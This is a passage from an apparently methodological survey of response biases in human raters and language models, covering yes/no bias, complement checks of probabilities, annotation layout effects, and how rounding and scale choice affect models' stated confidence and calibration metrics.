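When the correct answers are known, researchers can measure a bias towards "yes" without a neutral question. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short inferences, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They also asked whether such conclusions were false, which swaps the correct answers. Their measure of bias is accuracy where "yes" is correct minus accuracy where "no" is correct, so a model that always says yes scores +1. Fifteen models scored above zero and fourteen below, with scores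 ranging from +0.84 to −0.66. The direction varied even within the Qwen 3 family, which scored +0.53 with 1.7 billion parameters, −0.57 with 4 billion, +0.28 with 8 billion and −0.39 with 14 billion.

The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so these figures are for quick answers. For strong models, much of the apparent bias comes from negated questions. On plain questions, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly judged 89% of the valid inferences and 87% of the invalid ones, which suggests no bias. Its overall score was −0.25 because it rarely gave the expected "yes" when a negated question concerned an invalid inference. Some of these errors may come from ordinary English usage. "Is it not correct that she will be there?" often means "Surely she will be there?", so a model that answers "no" may have understood the logic. Across all models, accuracy was 33.6% on questions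 with "not correct" or "not valid", compared with 52.3% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid".

A tendency to answer "no" can also reflect real caution. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether it was wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. Of the 21 models with a threshold they could measure well, 18 said yes less often than the facts warranted. The researchers then reversed the question, asking for example whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "no" meant going ahead. A cautious model holds back under both wordings, while a model that is merely biased towards the word "no" holds back under the first and goes ahead too readily under the second. Of 16 models tested both ways, 12 were cautious and four were mainly biased towards the word. The same check would suit a model judge that rarely calls replies toxic, since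 its "no" could reflect either a high threshold for toxicity or a bias towards the word.

### Differences between models

The largest comparison of models with people, by Meyer and colleagues, did not find that most models lean towards "yes", which we would expect if they had copied agreement bias from human writing. Meyer and colleagues gave the personality questionnaire to 56 models and correlated each respondent's average answer to ordinary items with their average answer to reversed ones. Real differences in personality make this correlation negative, because people who agree with one kind of item reject the other, while differences in agreement bias make it positive.

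| | Correlation between ordinary and reversed items | Share of differences due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20,993 people | −0.69 to −0.82 | 9% to 16% |
| 56 models | +0.61 to +0.81 | 81% to 90% |

The models' biases went in both directions. Meyer and colleagues argue that neither yea-saying nor training models to please users explains this, since either should bias all the models the same way. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed positive when those models were excluded.

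The 81% to 90% is a share of the differences between models, not of a typical model's answers. If developers had trained all models to have nearly the same personality, small biases would account for most of the remaining differences, so the size of the bias is worth checking separately. Among commercial models, the bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about double the human median on openness and extraversion. Open models were more biased on average, with only a weak tendency for larger ones to be less biased.

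Agreement among a model's answers can also be misleading. On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of internal consistency, with a maximum of 1) between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a stable trait. On balanced questionnaires, alpha fell below zero. A developer who tested a judge with ten statements that all described replies as toxic could be misled in the same way, because a judge that agreed with every statement would look perfectly consistent.

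### Complement checks

Reversed items have a counterpart for probabilities. The probability of a claim and the probability of its denial should sum to one, and a complement check asks for both separately. If q₀ is the probability given to the claim and q₁ the probability given to the denial, the discrepancy is

$$\delta = q_0 + q_1 - 1$$

Suppose a model judge gives a 70% probability that a reply contains a threat and, in a separate conversation, a 50% probability that it doesn't. The discrepancy is +0.20. A simple repair is to convert the second answer into a probability of a threat, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and average it with the first:

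$$\frac{0.7 + (1 - 0.5)}{2} = 0.6$$

The repaired probabilities are 60% and 40%. If the reply contains a threat, the squared errors of the original answers are 0.09 and 0.25, an average of 0.17. The repaired answers each have a squared error of 0.16. The repair always lowers the average error by δ²/4, here 0.01, but in this case it raised the error of the better original answer from 0.09 to 0.16.

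A model that always answers 50% passes the check, so passing does not show that a model is accurate. Failing is informative only if the two statements are exact opposites. "Toxic" and "harmless" are not, because a reply can be rude without being either. The check also does not apply to questions about which labels are reasonable, since both labels can be reasonable for a borderline output.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, October 2026) applies the check to simulations of how opinions spread. Each simulated person, or agent, is a language model that sees its own last estimate of the probability that a claim is true, along with its neighbours' estimates, then reports a new one. To reverse a request, the researchers replaced the claim with its denial and every probability p with 1 − p. For example, an agent at 70% with neighbours at 20% and 80% became an agent at 30% with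 neighbours at 80% and 20%. The information is the same, so the new estimates for the claim and its denial should sum to one.

Paired reports from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, summed to 1.18 on average across 2,304 states from a running simulation. When the researchers restored a source text that settled the claim, the sum dropped to 0.89, so the model did not simply favour whatever claim it saw. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations, the average sum was 1.19. That average understates the inconsistency, because sums above and below one partly cancel out. The typical pair's sum differed from one by 0.33.

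Imel and Qi also measured the effect of paraphrases, because any change of wording might move a model's answers. They tested three small models on simple worlds with two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. Switching to the opposite claim produced discrepancies two to ten times as large as the changes from a paraphrase. Difficulty with the word "not" can't be the whole explanation, because an opposite claim such as "the token is blue" doesn't contain it.

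When Qwen could see which outcome had occurred, it was usually consistent but sometimes contradicted itself badly. Of its 288 pairs, 215 summed to exactly one, yet the average discrepancy was 0.17, so the other 73 must have been off by about 0.67 on average. Averaging the two answers is a poor remedy for such contradictions because it produces a number near 50%. When the researchers fed repaired reports back into the simulation for five rounds, only one of the three models ended with a lower error than it had with the better of the two original wordings. These results come from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and may not apply to much larger ones.

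### Layout and item order

How questions are arranged on a screen can change labels even when the wording stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three labels per tweet in each layout. All groups read the same definitions.

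| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters found a quarter more hate speech with the fourth layout than with the first. A single screen produced the lowest rates of both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect this design is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. Low effort could explain the low rates, since a rater who has ticked one box can move on without considering the other. When raters went through all the tweets twice, once for each label, those who applied a label in the second round used it less than those who applied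 it in the first, perhaps because they were tired.

In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues summarise, by contrast, raters who saw both questions on one screen called more tweets offensive (40.0%) than raters who saw either two-screen version (35.4% and 33.8%). Layout affects the labels, but a team can't assume that a single screen will lower its rates. The experiments also don't show which layout gives the right answer, because there is no independent record of which tweets are hateful.

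The effect carried over to classifiers. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, separately on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the version trained on single-screen labels had the lowest accuracy, 77.2% compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others, averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets. This comparison is slightly unfair to the single-screen version, because four fifths of the test labels came from the other layouts. The single-screen version also made different predictions. Agreement between its predictions and those of the other four was 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the other four (1 is perfect agreement). The layout a company chooses for its raters could therefore change which posts its moderation filter flags.

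An item's position in the queue also affects its label. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that raters became less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. The change was small but statistically significant. Raters getting tired could explain it, as could their standards shifting after many nasty tweets. If every rater sees the items in the same order, later items will look milder than they are, and adding more raters won't fix this. Giving each rater a different random order spreads the effect evenly over the items.

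Beck also found that people reviewing labels suggested by an AI system corrected fewer of them when they had to supply the right value for each error they reported. A form that requires corrections can therefore make the AI system look more accurate than one where reviewers only mark whether a label is wrong.

### The same changes for people and models

*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested people and models with the same changes to the same instructions, whereas most comparisons between the two rely on separate studies with different questions. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text is and to name the emotion in it. For each task, the study compared a basic instruction with nine variants, which included typos, capital letters, a different order of labels, added definitions and a request to be careful. Ten people answered each item under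 each instruction, and five open models answered 100 times.

The researchers measured how far the answers moved from those given under the basic instruction. On average, people's answers moved by 0.32 and models' by 0.22. The larger human figure doesn't necessarily mean that people are more sensitive to the instruction, because ten people would rarely give the same set of answers as another ten even if the instruction stayed the same. Variation between instructions is a more useful sign of sensitivity, and the human figure hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.03 compared with 0.14 for the models. When the labels on the offensiveness scale appeared in reverse order, people's answers moved by 0.32, about their average for any change, while Mixtral 8x7B's moved by 0.48, more than double the model average.

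People's answers shifted by a statistically significant amount in 8 of the 18 comparisons. New sets of labels had the clearest effect, as expected, since they change the options themselves. Reversing the labels also had a significant effect on the offensiveness task, as did typos in the labels and the instruction "be careful" on the emotion task. The significance tests probably overstate some of these effects because they treat all answers as independent. Each person labelled about 20 texts under one instruction, so a few harsh raters could shift the results for a whole condition.

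A change to a question may shift people's and models' answers in the same direction, but not by the same amount or for the same reason. Tjuatja and colleagues tested only direction. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) provides evidence on size and cause by repeating a 2019 experiment on probability judgements with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The experiment describes a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants estimate the chance that each is the doctor, learn that one of them has performed surgery, and estimate again. They also estimate what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, either before or after the other questions. This order affected the second estimate for Claude (effect size r = 0.74), GPT-4o (r = 0.54) and people (r = 0.33).

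This r measures how much more often one order gives the higher answer when answers are paired at random, one from each order. A larger r therefore does not mean a larger shift in percentage points. When Claude estimated the shares first, all 210 of its second estimates were 100%. When it estimated them last, the median was 95%. This shift of about five points gave a high r because Claude's answers varied little. People's answers vary more, so the same shift would give them a lower r.

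The cause also seems to differ. If p is the first estimate that a person is the doctor, and d and n are the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery, then after learning that this person has operated, the probability should be

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,n}$$

In at least 99% of sessions, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0%. With n at zero, the formula gives 100% for any p above zero. A model that has just written "0%" may therefore put the second estimate at 100%, while one that has not yet estimated the shares may put it lower. People tended to think that some nurses perform surgery, so the same reasoning would not have led them to 100%. In a second experiment, about pilots and flight attendants, question order changed the models' estimates but not people's.

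How closely a model's reactions to wording must match people's depends on what the model is used for. A company that tries out a questionnaire on simulated respondents may only want to know which wordings could cause trouble, and for that the model only needs to get the direction of an effect right. To correct its results for a bias, the company would also need the size to match. Predicting the effect of a wording that nobody has tried on people requires some confidence that the effect has the same cause in models as in people, and the early models gave little reason for that confidence. Changes of wording have less effect on people who are sure of their opinions. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models, using how much a model's answers varied as a measure of its uncertainty, and found no sign of it in seven of their nine models.

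## Round numbers and scale limits in stated confidence

A form that asks for a whole-number percentage allows 101 answers, but people and models use only a few of them. Someone who writes 70% usually means "about 70%". Rounding to the nearest ten does little harm, because it moves an answer by at most five points, and errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out in an average. Answers of 50% are a bigger problem, because some people write 50% when they have no idea.

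### When "50%" means "I don't know"

In the 1990s, several surveys asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and got an unexpectedly large number of answers at exactly 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this "blip" in two studies to open-ended questions, where people can write any number. The blip disappeared when they offered a scale with explicit response options. They concluded that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", as a way of saying they have no idea.

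A few such answers can distort an average. Suppose 80 of 100 people put the risk of some disease at 4%, and the other 20 write 50 because they don't know. The average is 13.2%, more than three times the estimate of the people who had one. The median is still 4%, so when an event is rare, a large gap between the average and the median can be a sign that some people wrote 50 because they didn't know. This check doesn't work for borderline outputs, where 50% is often a sensible answer.

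Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, found fewer "fifty-fifty" answers on visual scales than on open-ended questions. Answers in every format were related to people's health behaviour and outcomes, slightly more strongly for the visual scales. People with good and poor number skills both liked a visual linear scale best.

Another option is to ask people what they meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012), 1,020 people judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then said whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. A labelling team could put the same question next to its slider. If the team has already collected its data, it can estimate how many 50s are excess and redistribute them, as in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002). This can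 improve an average, but it doesn't identify which raters had no opinion.

### The numbers models choose

Models also use few values, though mostly different ones. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, two models could report any confidence from 0 to 1 but used at most 11 levels, all multiples of 0.1. The study's verbal scale had six levels.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether the scale itself affects the quality of these reports. Six main models answered 1,000 four-option general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 1,319 maths problems from GSM8K, and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. After each answer, the model gave its confidence as a whole number. The prompt always defined the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty. The table shows the results for the usual 0–100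 scale.

| Model | Commonest report | Share of reports | Accuracy when giving it | Share of three commonest | Different values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
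| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

Gemini reported a confidence of 100 for more than two thirds of its answers and got about a fifth of those wrong. On MMLU, it was right 83% of the time when it reported 100, compared with 82% overall, so a report of 100 gave almost no information about whether that answer was right.

Confidence reports can be informative even if they use few values. A model that reported 100 for every right answer and 99 for every wrong one would discriminate perfectly between them. We therefore can't tell which scale is best from the number of values used. Dai and Wang used meta-d′, a measure from psychology.

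### What meta-d′ measures

Mistakes are easier to notice on some tasks than on others, so AUROC partly reflects how easy the task was. Meta-d′ is meant to separate the ease of the task from the quality of the confidence reports. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, explain the standard version, which needs a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative.

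The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of evidence on a line, and that the evidence from positive and negative sentences forms two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2.

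An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same evidence as its answers, and would be more confident the further a sentence was from the boundary between "positive" and "negative". Meta-d′ is the d′ this observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If a model has a d′ of 2 but its ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, its efficiency ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′, is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers.

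Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each estimate used 10,000 to 20,000 sentences. The efficiency ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC tended to rise with d′ (rank correlation 0.9), so comparing AUROC across tasks could be misleading. For example, DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral judging whether sentences came from speech or writing, but a lower efficiency ratio.

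### Results on different scales

Dai and Wang varied the scale's fineness, from 0–5 to 0–100, and raised its lower limit in steps until the range was 60–100. They also tried unusual ranges such as 0–73 and 3–38, which have few familiar round numbers near their ends. The table shows the efficiency ratios they report.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
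| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA-4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The 0–20 scale had the highest ratio for every model, including a seventh, Llama-3-8B, that Dai and Wang added as a check. Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between these scales. The 0–20 scale's advantage over 0–100 also stayed the same when they made the models' output more random or reworded the prompt. It was 0.03 for GPT-5.2 in both checks and 0.07 for Maverick, which they tested only with more random output. They recommend 0–20 as an alternative to 0–100.

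Raising the scale's lower limit from 0 to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered every ratio. The models didn't spread their reports over the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered about 12 points on the 0–100 scale and about 3 points on the 60–100 scale.

On the 3–38 scale, the share of reports clearly outside the permitted range ran from 8.6% for GPT-5.2 to 21.2% for Qwen3-30B. Multiples of five still made up 58% to 68% of reports, although they are 7 of the 36 available numbers. Even changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–97 lowered the ratio by 0.02 for all six models, which Dai and Wang take as a sign that 100 is an especially strong anchor.

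### Fixed cut-offs and the advantage of 0–20

These ratios are not the standard ones. Four-option questions and open maths problems don't have the two possible answers that the method requires, so Dai and Wang calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from confidence, split by whether the answer was right:

$$z\bigl(P(\text{confidence} > t \mid \text{right})\bigr) - z\bigl(P(\text{confidence} > t \mid \text{wrong})\bigr)$$

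For d′, the cut-off t is the model's "own Type-1 decision criterion", which is not specified further. For meta-d′, it is 0.9 or 0.95, after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1. If both measures used the same cut-off, their ratio would be exactly 1 for any model. The ratio therefore compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers at two different cut-offs. It does not show how much of the evidence behind an answer is reflected in the confidence report.

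Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, stopped using the ratio for this reason. An earlier version of that paper had applied it to open questions, where both of its terms come from the same table of confidence and correctness. Cacioli found that the ratio is then pinned near 1 and mostly reflects whether the evidence varies more for right answers or for wrong ones. The replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

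$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

H is the entropy of right and wrong answers, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that entropy. The result is 0 if confidence gives no information about whether an answer is right. The formula doesn't require a two-choice task or normal distributions.

Dividing Dai and Wang's meta-d′ for Maverick by the ratio gives a d′ of about 2.01 on the 0–100 scale and 1.94 on the 0–20 scale. A standard d′ depends only on the answers, yet this d′ was lower on 0–20 even though accuracy was slightly higher. Maverick's ratio was about 8.5% higher on 0–20, but its meta-d′ was only about 5% higher. The rest of the ratio's increase comes from the smaller d′ in the denominator.

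The fixed cut-offs are a further problem, because they select different numbers of scale points in each format.

| Scale | Reports above 0.9 | Reports above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

Suppose a model has only three levels of certainty: 90%, 95% and 100%. Of its right answers, 20% are at the lowest level, 40% at the middle and 40% at the highest. For its wrong answers, the shares are 50%, 35% and 15%. With the cut-off at 0.9, reports of 95 and 100 count as high, and the 0–100 scale gives a meta-d′ of z(0.80) − z(0.50) = 0.84. With the cut-off at 0.95, only reports of 100 count as high, and meta-d′ is z(0.40) − z(0.15) = 0.78.

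On a 0–20 scale, certainty levels of 90%, 95% and 100% correspond exactly to 18, 19 and 20. If the model uses these numbers, meta-d′ stays at 0.78. But if it reports 20 instead of 19 because 20 is rounder, its reports of 95% certainty move above the 0.95 cut-off, and meta-d′ rises to 0.84 although only the rounding has changed. A 0–10 scale has no equivalent of 95%, so meta-d′ is 0.84 if the model rounds up to 10 and 0.78 if it rounds down to 9.

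This gain of 0.06 is similar to the real gains in the seven models, where meta-d′ rose by 0.03 to 0.12 when the scale changed from 0–100 to 0–20. With other shares, the same rounding could lower meta-d′ or leave it unchanged. Moving the cut-off would have no effect if the evidence for right and wrong answers formed bell curves of equal width, but Cacioli used token probabilities from four small open models and found width ratios (wrong to right) between 0.78 and 1.18. At a ratio of 0.78, moving the cut-off up by half the wrong-answer curve's standard deviation raises meta-d′ by 0.11, nearly the largest gain that Dai and Wang report.

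GPT-5.2 changed how it reported confidence when the scale changed. On 0–100, its reports on MMLU concentrated on 90, 95 and 100. These are equivalent to 18, 19 and 20 on 0–20, where only 20 is a multiple of five. The most common report was 95, at 40.8%, so 100 can't have made up more than 41%. Even if every multiple of five it used besides these three had also converted to a multiple of five, the total would have been about 53%. But 61.3% of its reports on 0–20 were multiples of five, so it didn't simply convert its usual answers, and some reports may have crossed a cut-off.

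The whole advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 could therefore come from the cut-offs and the unusual d′, though the published figures don't show that it does. Chance is an unlikely explanation because all seven models improved, but similar rounding and identical cut-offs could also push them all in the same direction. The checks with other prompts and more random output used the same measure, so they don't rule this out. AUROC for each scale would be more informative because it needs no cut-off, but Dai and Wang report it only for 0–100.

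The cut-offs also complicate the other comparisons. A report of 95 converts to 0.95 on the 0–100 scale and 0.98 on the 0–97 scale, and only the second is above the higher cut-off. Likewise, a report of 90 is above the lower cut-off only on the 0–97 scale. Changing the top of the scale from 100 to 97 therefore reclassifies the most common answers of four of the six models. On the 60–100 scale, by contrast, 95 converts to 0.875 and counts as low at both cut-offs. On that scale, at least, the narrower spread of reports is independent evidence that the models made fewer distinctions.

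Some of the paper's figures also contradict one another. For every 1,000 MMLU questions, they imply that Gemini would have reported 100 for about 549 right and 112 wrong answers, and lower confidence for the other 271 right and 68 wrong answers. Even if all 271 had higher confidence than all 68, AUROC would be 0.59, counting ties as half. The same calculation gives maximums of 0.63 and 0.64 on the other two question sets, yet Dai and Wang report an average of 0.79. For Qwen3-30B, the highest possible average is 0.69, but the reported one is 0.74. Other studies also found that reports cluster, so that conclusion is safe, but the reported advantage of the 0–20 scale needs replication.

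### Why piled-up values make calibration error unstable

The choice of bins has little effect on expected calibration error (ECE) when confidence takes many values, because only a few answers lie near the edge of a bin. But if a model mostly reports 90, 95 and 100, moving one edge can shift a third of all answers into another bin.

Suppose a model reports 90% on 50 answers and gets 47 right, then reports 95% on another 50 and gets 45 right. It is underconfident by four points on the first group and overconfident by five on the second.

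| Bins | Which answers share a bin | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, with 90% counted in the top bin | All 100 | 0.005 |
| Ten, with 90% counted in the bin below | 50 in each | 0.045 |
| Twenty, with 90% and 95% each opening a bin | 50 in each | 0.045 |

If all 100 answers fall in the same bin, the two errors almost cancel. A software default for assigning edge values to bins can therefore change the result ninefold.

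The real differences are smaller but still matter. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU with the 0–100 scale, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. With ten bins that each held the same number of answers, the ECE was 0.051.

The choice of bins also affects the case for the 0–20 scale. Dai and Wang found that this scale had the lowest ECE however many equal-width bins they used, but its advantage almost disappeared when each bin held the same number of answers.

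| Model and scale | Bins of equal width | Bins with equal numbers of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

With so few values, a team hardly needs bins. It can report accuracy separately for each common value, as in the table of favourite numbers above, though it would still have to group rare values. "Right 79% of the time when it reports 100" is easier to interpret than an ECE of 0.15, and it doesn't depend on where a bin begins.

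### Rejecting the least confident answers

Developers often use stated confidence to decide which answers to withhold or send to a person. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows how this choice is limited when many answers share the same confidence value. Qwen3-32B labelled 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative and stated its confidence in each label. It used eight confidence values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%, so reaching at least 98% accuracy required rejecting about two fifths of the answers.

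Researchers compare methods by plotting the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected and measuring the area under the curve. When there are few thresholds, they must decide how to fill the gaps between them. Linear interpolation connects the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the next threshold. This choice changed the ranking of methods on four classification tasks.

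| Method, with Qwen3-32B | Area, linear | Area, stepwise | Share of reports at five commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated confidence when naming the two likeliest labels | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

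Agreement among samples fell from first place to last. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only four methods were compared because Claude's token probabilities were unavailable, and agreement again fell from first to last. The end of the curve can explain a drop of this size. By convention, accuracy is 100% once a team has rejected everything. Suppose all four samples agree on 80% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of those. A straight line from 70% to 100% averages 85% over that part of the curve, although no threshold achieves more than 70%. This adds 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 to the area under the curve, close to the actual drop of 0.125.

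Merdjanovska and colleagues call stepwise interpolation the correct method. It is better at the end of the curve, but elsewhere it can be too strict, because a team can reject some of the tied answers at random. In the film-review example, about 140 answers lay between the two thresholds, and 95% of them were right. Rejecting about 23 of these at random would bring the expected accuracy of all the answers kept to 98%, with only 26% of all answers rejected. But because the 140 answers are tied, the choice of which ones go to a person would be arbitrary.

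Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits the model writes. When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to other digits in each position. The method takes the average over all of them:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The weighted confidence is 87 + 4 = 91. This is an approximation because the units-digit probabilities assume that the model has already written 9, and they might differ if it had written 8. The formula also leaves out 100, the answer some models give most often.

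On the film reviews, the number of different confidence values rose from 8 to 630, and reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%. This is a large improvement over rejecting all tied answers together, but rejecting tied answers at random would do at least as well in this example. Averaged over the four tasks, the stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736. Averaging four sampled confidence reports gave about the same area (0.734) but took four times as much compute.

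However, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changed (0.235 to 0.234), so most of the new distinctions do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The method gives a team finer control over how many answers to reject, but it can't make a confidence report based on poor information much more informative. It also works only where the provider reveals token probabilities.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also compared a 0–100 scale with a 0–9 scale. The stepwise area for ordinary stated confidence on the two scales was 0.713 and 0.716 for Qwen, and 0.771 and 0.773 for Claude. Offering a tenth as many values made almost no difference, as we would expect if the models weren't using most of them. The researchers did not test a 0–20 scale.

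### Likelihood ratings by people and models

The studies above asked models whether their own answers were right. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people and models the same questions about everyday events. One item describes a drought and asks how likely the crops are to have perished as a result, and another asks whether the water became contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of the 210 items on a slider from 0 to 100. Eight models rated each item 30 times by writing a number. Both groups saw the same guide, which gave descriptions such as "totally even chance" for 50 and "highly likely" for 85 to 94.

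People's ratings clustered near the bottom, middle and top of the scale, but many fell in between. The models' ratings clustered near the two ends and rarely fell near the middle, though GPT-5 avoided the middle less than the others did. People and models mostly agreed on items that people rated very likely or very unlikely, but not on items that people rated near the middle. Unreliable human ratings don't explain this disagreement, because when 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their averages had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original ones.

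The models' ratings also varied less than people's on almost every item. This is partly expected, because 30 answers from one model are more like 30 answers from one person than answers from 30 people. Kamath and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by giving the models different personas and pooling all eight models. Pooling brought the ratings closer to the human ones, but neither method produced a human-like spread. Higher temperatures didn't either, and often made the models produce endless random text before their ratings could vary that much.

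Kamath and colleagues connect the extreme ratings with the overconfidence that other studies have found in models. They can't test this with their items, because nobody knows how often such droughts kill the crops. When models give a rating of 90 and people give 60, the models may be overconfident, or the people may be too cautious. The results do show that a model would be a poor substitute for human raters on items of medium likelihood.

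Rounding probably has somewhat different causes in people and models. Many people answer 50 because they are thinking of "fifty-fifty" as a way to say "I don't know", and these answers disappear when people can see the response options. Models tend to give 90, 95 or 100 when judging their own answers, and in the study by Kamath and colleagues they rarely gave values in the middle of the scale, even though the prompt described the whole scale.

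Dai and Wang suggest that models prefer round numbers because these are common in their training text. Among the five most likely tokens when two open models reported confidence, multiples of five had 92% to 94% of the probability on a 0–100 scale and 67% to 70% on a 0–20 scale. These shares closely tracked how often the models reported such numbers, which is almost inevitable because a model's reports come from its token probabilities. Supporting the explanation would require evidence about the training text. If it is right, models' preference for round numbers comes partly from people's rounding, which is one reason the text contains so many of them.

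Alternatively, the models may have only a few levels of certainty to report. Researchers could test this by replacing the numbers 0 to 20 with the letters A to U. A model that merely tends to pick round numbers should then use more of the scale, while one with few levels of certainty should still use only a few letters. Researchers would also have to shuffle the letters between runs, since models may pick some letters more often than others whatever they stand for.

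## How overconfidence depends on the form of the question

Rounding moves a stated confidence by a few points, but changing the form of the question can change apparent overconfidence by much more, even if the belief behind the answer stays the same. For example, there are at least four ways to ask how sure someone is of their rough estimate of Burma's population.

| Form | Example | Typical human result |
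|---|---|---|
| Choose and rate | Which has more people, Burma or Nepal? How sure are you, from 50% to 100%? | Almost no overconfidence |
| Rate a statement | How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that Burma has more than 10 million people? | Slight overconfidence |
| Produce a range | Give the smallest range that you are 90% certain contains Burma's population. | Extreme overconfidence |
| Judge a range | How likely is it that Burma's population is between 25 and 60 million? | Much less overconfidence than when producing a range |

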